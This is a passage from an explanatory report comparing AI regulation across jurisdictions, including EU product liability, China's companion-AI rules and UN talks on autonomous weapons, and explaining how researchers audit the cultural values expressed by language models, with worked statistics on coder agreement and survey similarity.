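The coders agree on 60 + 20 = 80 answers, but because both chose "strict liability" 70% of the time, they would often have agreed by chance. If each had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "strict liability" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "other" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 0.58.

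Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled. With pₒ for observed agreement and pₑ for chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common rule of thumb, 0.52 is "moderate". With only 100 answers, the margin of error is about 0.19, so the true figure could be from roughly 0.33 to 0.71.

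The coders agreed less often on the rarer label, "other". When coder A chose it, coder B agreed in only 20 of 30 cases. The two should review their 20 disagreements for a cause, which may well be that "strict liability" covers both the product rule and the car keeper's rule. They could split that label into "pays only if there was a defect" and "pays with or without a defect", then test the new labels on answers they haven't seen. Kappa measures only consistency, so two coders who relied on the same bad translation could score a perfect 1.

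### The law in late 2026

An EU directive tells member states what their law must achieve, and each state then passes its own act. The deadline for the Product Liability Directive was 9 December 2026, and states' progress varied widely. In June only Hungary had adopted its law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. By August, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted theirs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted twelve more countries with drafts, another seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its act in October. On 4 December Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department expected to meet the deadline.

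A delay in transposing a directive can affect an injured person's claim, because she generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although national courts must read existing law in line with it as far as they can. If Ireland transposes the directive later than Germany, someone hurt by a care robot in Cork may have a weaker claim than someone hurt by the same model in Hamburg. Coding the EU as a single row would hide this difference.

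Some differences between national laws will last. Finland holds manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale, while Germany generally does not. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier for victims to benefit from a presumption of defect, but the law firm Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this.

The table simplifies the position in six jurisdictions.

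| Jurisdiction | Liability for harm | Legal personhood for AI | Duties on human-like companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Manufacturers pay for defects, including in software, without proof of fault, for products marketed after 8 December 2026; national law governs other claims | No | Tell users they are dealing with an AI; no harmful manipulation |
| USA | Mainly state law on carelessness and defective products; courts differ on whether software alone is a product | No; Idaho and Utah have ruled it out by statute | State laws, including New York's and California's, require disclosure and a response to suicidal users |
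| China | Manufacturers pay for defective products; others usually pay if at fault | No | National regulation since 15 July 2026 |
| Japan | Manufacturers pay for defective physical goods, robots included; others usually pay if at fault | No | No dedicated statute |
| South Korea | As in Japan; operators of certified pavement robots must also carry insurance | No | Tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, since January 2026 |
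| Brazil | Suppliers pay for defective consumer products and services without proof of fault | No | No dedicated national statute |

Some entries are less reliable than others. "No dedicated statute" is a weak finding because one overlooked law would disprove it. The Brazilian entries need the most checking. Digital Watch's *Overview of AI policy in 10 jurisdictions* described a general AI bill, number 2338/2023, as under review in December 2024, and a later vote could change all three entries. The American entry on companions will also go out of date quickly, because any of the fifty state legislatures can pass a new law.

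Britain, which isn't in the table, is easy to record wrongly. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. The consultation runs until January 2027, so a database that lists the proposal beside the EU directive has to show that only the directive is law.

The personhood column has the same entry for every country. Barfield and colleagues write that current law doesn't allow robots to be legal persons. In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but such resolutions don't change anyone's rights, and the Commission never proposed the status. Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hong Kong. Barfield and colleagues leave open whether this was more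 than publicity. A coder could record the announcement as an official statement and note that its legal effect is unknown.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China has the most detailed national rules in the last column. Five government agencies issued them on 10 April 2026. They apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the rules article by article.

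Providers may not encourage emotional dependence, manipulate users into unreasonable decisions or design a service to replace real social contact. They must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, remind users of this if they show signs of addiction, and let users leave without trying to keep them talking. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and those under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Providers must submit a safety assessment to the provincial internet authority before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The rules also restrict political content, as China's earlier rules on generative AI do.

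Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), which a Chinese government website carried, reports that the rules encourage companionship services for the elderly. Older users get guidance, prominent risk warnings and prompt answers to requests for help.

If Annie lived in Shanghai, the regulation would probably cover her robot if it kept her company, but probably not if it only fetched things and gave reminders. A provider that detects a threat to a user's life must step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. One refused tablet would rarely be such a threat, although a week without heart medicine might be. The regulation would therefore require a message to Annie's daughter in an emergency, while other law, such as privacy law, would govern an ordinary refusal.

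董 and 汪 criticise the rules for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and want mental condition to count as well. This would suit Annie, who is old but thinks clearly. They also want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which would help when one company makes the robot and another supplies the model that generates its speech.

The fines are small for a large company. Most run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the highest is 200,000 yuan, about 30,000 US dollars. An order to stop the service would do a large company far more damage. The rules don't specify whether they apply to foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins thinks they probably don't.

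Secondary accounts disagree about what the regulation covers. Economic Information Daily includes customer service among the fields of human-like services, whereas Latham & Watkins list it among the services that the final text expressly excludes. The December draft referred to emotional interaction but did not yet include the word "continuing". A coder who relied on the newspaper or the draft would get the scope wrong, so the source field should cite the final text and its article numbers.

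### Culture, legal tradition, industry or politics?

The liability column offers little support for reading the table as a picture of national values, such as protecting elders in China or leaving people alone in the United States. All six jurisdictions make manufacturers pay for harm caused by at least some defective products without proof of carelessness, partly because some countries borrowed from others. Japan and South Korea wrote their product liability acts after studying American case law and the EU's 1985 directive. Ireland and Finland share a rule because both belong to the EU. When countries copy a rule or receive it from the same legislature, having that rule in common is weak evidence that they share the values behind it.

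Industry and party politics also shape the text of a law. Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) summarises a hearing on the liability bill in the German parliament in April 2026. The chamber of industry and commerce warned that the bill would harm Germany as a place to do business, and asked for better protection of trade secrets. The federation of consumer organisations wanted stronger rights to evidence, including from third parties. Parliament then amended one provision to extend disclosure to third parties and add an expert review to protect trade secrets, so each side got part of what it had asked for. All of these groups were German, so a theory of German culture would not have predicted the amendment.

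The absence of a law can also have political causes. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in late 2025. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, links the withdrawal to worries about over-regulation that arose after the United States turned towards deregulation. Law also does not simply follow public opinion. Americans were among the most concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey, yet the United States has no general federal statute on it.

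Culture may have more influence on rules about companionship, sex and family. Religion plainly matters to these questions, and the value surveys found some of the widest gaps between countries on them. Barfield and colleagues write that sex with a robot would be a crime in Muslim nations under Islamic law, but their support is a 2012 article on the ethical and legal implications of sex robots from an Islamic perspective. Muslim nations include dozens of jurisdictions with different criminal codes, and a coder would need the statute or a court decision from each.

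China and the American states are regulating AI companions in response to similar fears. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* lists emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, especially to minors and older adults, among the concerns in China. Legislators in New York and California also acted to protect users in distress. The laws differ more in how they work. A Chinese provider files its assessment with the authorities before launch, whereas California lets an injured user sue. This difference could be explained at least as well by the two systems of government as by different views of loneliness.

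A better test would separate culture from legal tradition. Hong Kong shares much of its culture with the neighbouring province of Guangdong but kept the common law it had under British rule. If coders asked lawyers in Hong Kong, Guangdong and England about the same accidents, and Hong Kong's answers resembled England's, legal tradition would be the better explanation. Six rows are too few to decide between the two explanations, and even 27 EU states would not be 27 independent cases.

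### Ethics guidelines are not law

Ethics guidelines are easier to collect than law, and they look more alike. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena's *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), the review Jecker and Nakazawa relied on, covers 84 documents. No principle appeared in all of them, but transparency appeared in 73, fairness or justice in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

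Jobin and colleagues found that documents using the same words for their principles differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. Transparency meant explaining a machine's decisions in some documents and disclosing how a company uses data in others. A government and a robot maker could both endorse transparency and still disagree about whether Annie or her daughter may read the robot's log.

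The sample was also lopsided, with more than a third of the documents coming from the United States and Britain and none from any African or South American country. The search covered only a few European languages, so it may have missed guidelines written in others. The result is good evidence of a common vocabulary among organisations writing in Europe and North America by 2019, but poor evidence of worldwide agreement.

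The number of principles depends partly on the coder. Jobin and colleagues found 11 principles in their 84 documents. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, found eight themes in 36 documents, and Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, found 17 principles in 200. One team may treat "dignity" as a separate principle while another includes it under human rights, so the rise from 11 to 17 doesn't mean that six new principles emerged.

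A guideline can endorse both privacy and safety without settling which takes priority. Law has to resolve conflicts between them because judges must decide the cases before them. Guidelines can later become law, however. In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines whose requirements included human oversight, and the AI Act of 2024 made oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. A coder who had recorded the 2019 guidelines as law would have dated that duty five years before the Act, and even longer before the duty took effect.

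## Asking governments directly: autonomous weapons

Governments and organisations write laws and guidelines for their own purposes, so researchers can compare them only on the topics they cover. The alternative is to ask every government the same question. The United Nations did this in 2024 about lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. International humanitarian law, which governs how wars may be fought, applies to these weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically.

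### The call for views

In 2023 Austria introduced a resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, with 43 co-sponsors. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it in November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, as *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reported. The United States voted in favour. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241 on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). Ten fewer states took part in the second vote, so absences, rather than changes of mind, probably explain most of the fall from 164 to 152.

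In the resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect states' views on the problems these weapons raise and on the role of humans in the use of force. On 1 February 2024 the UN's disarmament office wrote to all member and observer states, and separately to the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry. It printed the replies that arrived by 25 May in the annexes of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024), a 179-page report usually cited as A/79/88. It posted later replies only on its website.

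The question was open, so each government decided which issues to address. The report's summary groups the answers by subject without naming the states. For example, "many" states stressed human control over the use of force, while "the view was also expressed" that a focus on meaningful human control was not useful. The summary doesn't define "many" or "several", and a view that "was expressed" might come from one small state or from a major military power. Readers have to consult the annex to find out which government holds a view.

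The report ends with Guterres's own conclusions, including a call for a binding treaty by 2026. A coder should not record this call as the position of the states that replied.

### 73 states or 58 submissions

Klare and Liang (2024) wrote in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* that the UN Secretary-General's report summarises the views of 73 states. Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, counted 58 submissions from states and groups of states in its *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). Of these, 49 came from individual states.

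Both figures can be right. The report's table of contents lists 43 replies from single states, two joint texts and a reply from the European Union. One joint text has 22 signatories, mostly in Latin America, and the other has 14 from several continents. Klare and Liang don't explain their figure, but the table of contents yields the same number:

| How the state took part | States |
|---|---|
| Sent its own reply | 43 |
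| Signed a joint text only | 17 |
| Belongs to the EU and took part only through the EU's reply | 14 |
| Subtract Palestine, an observer rather than a member state | −1 |
| **Total** | **73** |

The figure of 58 is a count of documents, some of which are missing from the printed annex. Automated Decision Research's overview includes individual replies from Brazil, Chile and Bosnia and Herzegovina that are not in the report, probably because these countries missed the deadline. The overview also covers a declaration by the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) and the summary of a conference in Vienna.

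Automated Decision Research found clear support for a binding treaty in 35 of the 58 submissions, or 60%. The share of countries could be higher or lower, because some countries contributed to more submissions than others. Costa Rica and Guatemala each signed both joint texts and also sent their own reply, so each contributed to three submissions, while India contributed to one.

### Five governments' answers

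Automated Decision Research's summaries of replies from five governments in different regions show how much a count leaves out. A dash means that the summary gives no position, although the government may have one.

| State | The word "lethal" | Human control | What to prohibit | New treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Drop it, because the law protects civilians from injury as well as death | Require meaningful human control over all systems that remain legal | Systems whose effects nobody can adequately explain, predict or control, and those that target people in ways that violate their dignity | Yes |
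| Brazil | — | Humanitarian law already implies it | Some systems, with regulation of the rest | Yes, through any forum that can produce one |
| Canada | — | Prefers "human involvement", which covers judgement and control; states should agree on how much the law requires | Sees various options | Undecided, because it is unclear what gaps a treaty would fill |
| Australia | Drop it, because these weapons can have non-lethal effects | No general standard, because the law doesn't expressly require one | — | Not at present |
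| China | Keep it, because dropping it confuses the issue | — | "Unacceptable" systems only | A legal instrument for "acceptable" systems, agreed by consensus |

Austria and Australia both want to drop the word "lethal" but disagree about a treaty. Brazil and Australia disagree about whether existing law requires human control, though both could accept that people should supervise these weapons. Brazil finds the requirement implicit in the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm, while Australia points out that no rule states it.

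The label "supports a prohibition" is even less informative, because it would apply to Austria, China and Cuba alike. Cuba wants to ban the manufacture, possession and use of all fully autonomous weapons. Austria would ban those that nobody can control and some that target people. China would ban only a category it calls unacceptable, and it warns that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence. Depending on how China defined that category, its ban might cover hardly any weapons that an army wants to build.

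The definition of an autonomous weapon also affects what a ban would cover. The Red Cross defines it as a weapon designed to select and attack targets without human intervention after activation. Some missile defences would fit this definition, and several states asked to exclude them because they are defensive and follow fixed rules. Several states also didn't want nominal human input to count as human control. Otherwise, a government could say a weapon is under human control if an operator has two seconds to approve each target the machine suggests, even though the operator changes nothing.

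China's answer on a treaty is the hardest to classify. It wants a legal instrument of some kind, but Klare and Liang, citing Stop Killer Robots, list it among countries that oppose a treaty or are undecided. In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, calls China's position calculated ambiguity, because the country says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

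### What non-reply hides

Of the UN's 193 members, 120 submitted no views by the deadline, either individually or through a group. They include at least 79 of the 152 states that had voted to collect views.

If n of N states reply and a share s of those favour a treaty, the share of all states in favour must lie between sn/N, if every state that did not reply is opposed, and (sn + N − n)/N, if every one of them agrees. For example, if 44 of the 73 participating states (about 60%) favoured a treaty, the share among all 193 could be from 23% to 85%.

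The votes give some idea of who stayed silent. According to Computer Weekly, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution in committee, while China, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Of these 13 states, only China, India, Israel and Russia replied (31%). Of the 164 supporters, at most 38 (23%) sent their own reply, or as many as 69 (42%) counting those covered by joint texts or the EU's reply. So supporters were apparently no more willing than sceptics to reply individually. They are better represented in the report because more of them belonged to groups that sent a joint text.

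A government may stay silent because it has no position, has no staff to write one, or would rather not commit itself. Lack of staff cannot be the whole explanation, since Kiribati and Malawi replied while Turkey and Saudi Arabia did not. Joint replies can hide differences between governments. The EU replied jointly, but in 2026 Austria, Belgium and Ireland proposed treaty negotiations while France and Germany reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement. A coder who assigned the EU's text to all 27 members would have missed that disagreement.

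### From many positions to one text

After the report, states continued the discussion under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. A group of government experts had been drafting elements of a possible instrument since 2024. In September 2026, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) reported that, before the agreement, American and Russian delegates had removed a requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike.

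On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5 to urge negotiations on an instrument. Excélsior lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

The parties to the weapons convention then met in Geneva for a review conference, which ended on 21 November. The Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, published in The Jerusalem Post, put support for binding rules at around 100 countries, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters midway through the week. The drop from 163 to about 100 does not necessarily mean that support fell, because the convention has 65 fewer members than the UN and the October resolution asked for "an instrument", which a state could support while hoping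 for a non-binding one.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the week.

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | As before, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
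| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account of the closed meetings rest on hearsay. But Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the conference president, Julien Thöni, also said some delegations objected to "negotiate". An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), confirmed the word "elaborate" and the lack of any commitment to binding rules.

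The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. Campaigners called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are fair, since the parties have agreed to produce an instrument but any one of them can still block it from becoming binding.

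Consensus among 128 parties is hard to reach even when nearly all agree. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. Allies don't decide independently, so the real chance differs, but one firm objection is enough to block a text. The final wording is therefore poor evidence of what the average government wants, though better evidence of the most that Russia would accept and of the majority's preference for a weak mandate over none.

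There is a serious case for the rule. In their 2024 replies, several states valued the expert group because it balances humanitarian concerns against self-defence and includes the countries with the most advanced weapons. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the group, as happened with the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States and Russia never joined that ban. A weak agreement that the main producers join may restrain more weapons than a strong one they reject, provided the final text contains some restraints.

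The consensus also excludes states outside the convention. Egypt told the disarmament committee in 2023 that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill, and it sent a reply in 2024. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, citing *The Guardian*, reported that Egypt's delegation shouted at the president on the last day in Geneva, after the conference had shut several non-member states out of the negotiations.

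### Culture or military interest?

The five opponents in October have no obvious culture in common, and the seven countries that proposed negotiations come from Europe, Latin America and Oceania. Comparing culturally similar countries is a better test of whether culture explains their positions. New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and Belgium proposed treaty negotiations, while their respective neighbours Australia, Britain, Germany and France were more reluctant. Australia did not support a treaty in its 2024 reply, and Antena 3 lists the other three among the developers of AI weapons that argued for a non-binding agreement in 2026. In all four pairs, the more reluctant country has the larger arms industry, which favours military interest over culture as an explanation.

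Four pairs are a small sample, and Australia's position may have changed since 2024. Austria and Ireland are also militarily neutral, and many of their citizens regard neutrality as part of the national identity, so culture and military interest can't be fully separated. Some countries don't fit the pattern. Ukraine is at war and relies heavily on drones, yet Antena 3 reports that it was open to a new protocol, as was China.

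Party politics also affects how governments vote. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the one in October 2026. It also supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed a similar one in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in January 2025, while American culture and the army's interest in such weapons changed little between the votes.

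Governments don't always share their citizens' worries either. Autonomous weapons were the use of AI on which Japanese respondents' worry most exceeded that of other respondents in the 2022 survey, but Antena 3 lists Japan's government among those opposed to a binding treaty.

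## Audits of the values that language models express

Researchers can ask a language model the same survey questions they ask people and see whose answers the model's resemble. Most of these audits measure the model's default values, so the auditor specifies no country or viewpoint.

### Turning answers into a similarity score

The auditor takes a multiple-choice question, often from the World Values Survey (WVS), and puts it to a language model many times. The model picks its words partly at random, so its answers can vary. The auditor counts how often each option comes up, and these counts form a distribution like the one a survey produces for a country.

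Suppose the question is whether a care robot should accept an older woman's refusal of her tablets. In one country 70% of people answer yes, 20% answer that it depends and 10% answer no. The model's answers split 10/20/70. A common way to compare the two is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of both, here 40/20/40. For the people's answers the calculation is:

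0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.37

The model's distribution is a mirror image, so it gives the same figure. The divergence is the average of the two, about 0.37 bits, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no answers in common). The distance is the square root of the divergence, about 0.60, and the similarity is 1 minus the distance, or 0.40. The auditor averages the similarity over all the questions and repeats the calculation for every country.

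This measure ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "very important", a model that always answers "rather important" scores 0, and so does one that always answers "not at all important". It also penalises consistency. A model that answered yes every time would score only 0.59 in the example, although yes is the country's most popular answer. A low score can therefore mean that the model's answers differ from most people's, or only that they vary less than the country's.

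### The first audits

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used this measure in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They put questions from the WVS and Pew's international surveys to a model from the AI company Anthropic. Its default answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not necessarily make the answers most like those of its speakers.

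*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. All five were close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and on the self-expression side of the map, but their positions between traditional and secular values varied considerably. With the later models, cultural prompting (telling a model to answer as a person from a named country would) improved the match with that country's values for 71–81% of countries. For the rest, the match stayed the same or got worse.

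### Models on the cultural map in 2026

In June 2026 *The Economist* put WVS questions to 25 newer models in English and placed them on the same map. All but one fell in the self-expression half, according to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash scored higher on self-expression than Sweden, the highest-scoring country. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* adds that DeepSeek was the most secular model and that the GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country.

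A model that scores beyond the Swedish average is still well within the range of human opinion. If individual Swedes' scores follow a normal curve, about 38% of Swedes score further out than a model 0.3 standard deviations past their average.

Some of the map's questions, such as those about happiness, petitions and national pride, also make little sense for a model. A model has no nationality, but the formula moves it towards the secular end if it answers that it is "not at all proud" of its nationality. Answers about abortion or obedience in children are better evidence, because they concern other people's conduct.

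Observers disagree about where the pattern comes from. In a post on business uses of AI, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) finds it unsurprising given the training data, while *The Economist* points to the later stage in which developers tune a model's answers. Talkie, the one exception on the map, gives some support to the first explanation. It was trained on texts published before 1931, and its answers were more conservative and less secular than those of the other models, though still less traditional than those of people in Latin America or Africa. But Talkie probably also differs from commercial chatbots in its later training, so its answers cannot show which explanation is right.

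### Which Europeans the answers resemble

A country's average answers don't show which of its people a model resembles. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model each of 47 questions 20 times in English, took its most frequent answer, and dropped eight questions that at least one model would not answer.

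They scored how closely each person's answers matched each model's, from 0 to 1. For a single question, the score is 1 − |a − b|/R, where a is the person's answer, b is the model's and R is the number of options. A two-point difference on a five-point scale gives 0.6. This score takes account of the order of the options, unlike the Jensen–Shannon measure.

The table shows the gaps between some groups, averaged over the ten models. The first group in each pair was closer to the models.

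| Groups | Gap in score |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

On a five-point question, a gap of 0.09 is a little under half a point. People with more education or higher incomes were closer to the models, as were less religious people. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions on gender equality and gay rights may explain part of the religious gap. People in the countryside or on farms were closer to the models than people in big cities, so the models' answers don't simply reflect those of educated city dwellers.

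Wightman and colleagues tested whether social make-up explained the differences between countries, such as Sweden's lead over Bulgaria, which has fewer graduates and more religious people. They reweighted each country's respondents so that all countries had roughly the same social make-up, and the differences hardly shrank. Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in people's scores, about as much as, or more than, 15 social characteristics combined.

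That result depends on which questions count as measuring values. For most of the models, country explained much less on the 21 portraits from Schwartz's questionnaire alone. The full set also includes opinions on subjects such as climate change and the European Union, where a country's politics and media may matter more.

The scores are also a poor way to rank the models, because the measure favors answers near the middle of the scale. Claude Opus 4.7, which often chose the middle, had the highest average, 0.745, and GPT-5.5 was among the lowest at 0.581. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always picks the midpoint scores 0.76 and one that always picks an end scores 0.60, even though the midpoint is no more common an answer than either end.

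### Models agree more than people do

Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that it is unclear what a model should do when a country's people disagree. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) examined whether models reproduce how much people in a country disagree. They used ten models, ten countries and 12 subject areas from the WVS. They asked each model to answer for each country using six versions of a prompt, which gave 60 sets of answers per country.

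Pothugunta and Lalor applied cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, separately to people and to models. In this method, the researcher calculates how closely each respondent's answers correlate with everyone else's. If a single shared pattern explains much of this correlation, the group has a strong consensus. The researcher then estimates the group's consensus answer to each question, giving more weight to respondents who fit the pattern well.

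| Subject | Consensus answers that match | Models' consensus compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80–100% | Stronger by 17 to 18 points |
| Corruption | 80–88% | Stronger by 12 to 23 points |
| Science and technology | 36–48% | Stronger by 15 to 20 points |
| Happiness and well-being | 36–44% | Weaker by 3 to 31 points |

The ranges cover two groups of countries, one more ethnically diverse than the other. The points are percentage points of variation that the shared pattern explains.

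On corruption, the models mostly reached the same consensus as people but agreed with one another more than people did. On science and technology, they agreed with one another on answers that people did not give. Part of this extra agreement probably comes from the study's design, because six sets of answers from one model are not like answers from six people. Pothugunta and Lalor also set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible. Most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

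Models can also understate the differences between countries. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of nearly all of Hofstede's dimensions, while the countries' real scores were much further apart. A model with this fault will look well matched to any country near the middle. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore proposed a score that also accounts for how far a model's answers for a country depart from the global average.

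### Chinese models and the language of the question

A model's values can differ from those of the country where its developer is based. Qwen and DeepSeek are Chinese, but both were at the secular or self-expressive extreme of *The Economist*'s map. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares ten Chinese and ten American models with people in both countries, and concludes that American values persist in the Chinese models. Developers in both countries train on much of the same web text, which may be the reason.

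Mediafax's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică vizibilă* reports that some Chinese models avoid or limit their answers on Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre, while many give progressive answers on same-sex marriage and gun control. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open questions about Chinese politics in several languages. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and described the violations as extensively documented. Ozerov concluded that the common view of Chinese models as firmly pro-government is too simple.

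His scale runs from −1 to +1. A response counts as pro-China if it agrees with an official position, portrays the government positively by Western liberal-democratic standards, or takes the side of government authority. The scale measures closeness to the Chinese government, so it cannot show whether a model shares the values of Chinese people. An accurate statement could also raise the score if the government makes the same claim.

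The language of a question can affect the answer more than the choice of model does, according to a Russian study described in the magazine *Profile* in August 2026. A study in *Nature*, reported by Mediafax, also found that answers vary with the language, and that they tend to be closer to the government's position for countries with little press freedom. This is probably because models learn each language from what people publish in it, and where the state controls the press, much of that text repeats the official line.

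Training data may explain the finding in Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026). Journalists can criticise a Western prime minister more freely than an autocrat, so models have more criticism of Western leaders to learn from. If so, a chatbot's mild answer about an autocrat is weak evidence that its developer favours him.

These results are compatible with the finding by Durmus and colleagues that translation doesn't necessarily bring answers closer to speakers' opinions. Answers can change a lot without getting closer, particularly if the available text reflects the speakers' government better than it reflects them. Language is also only a rough guide to country. A Russian speaker in Berlin may receive answers shaped by Moscow newspapers, and people speak Spanish in both Mexico City and Madrid. Both *The Economist* and Wightman and colleagues asked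 their questions only in English, so their results may not hold for someone who talks to a care robot in Finnish.

### Values and salience

In 2026 researchers asked models open questions about culture and found that the answers also brought up Japan and the United States more often than other countries. This finding concerns salience, or how readily a country comes up, which is easy to confuse with the values a model expresses. A model might use the Japanese tea ceremony as its example of a tradition because people have written so much about it, yet answer questions about religion and divorce much as Swedes do. Japan and the United States are also far apart on the cultural map, with Japan much more secular, so a model that often mentions both cannot be close to both in its values.

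Favouring a country is also different from sharing its values. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, publishes rankings in which models compare two countries at a time. The questions include which country's growing influence the model would welcome more and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. A model could rank Japan above Sweden on both questions and still have values closer to Sweden's.

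### Robots that choose whom to help first

Some auditors use dilemmas instead of survey questions. Takemoto gave models the Moral Machine's car-crash dilemmas in English, and Vida and colleagues did so in ten languages. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, replaced the car with a robot that must decide whom to help first. In one scenario, a companion robot can comfort either a child or a grandparent through a night of distress. In another, a robot can give a rehabilitation session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient.

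In nine scenarios set in care, education and public services, four models chose between a larger group and a smaller one, a younger person and an older one, or a person of high status and one of lower status. Each model answered in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. With four types of prompt and 100 repeats, this came to 57,600 choices.

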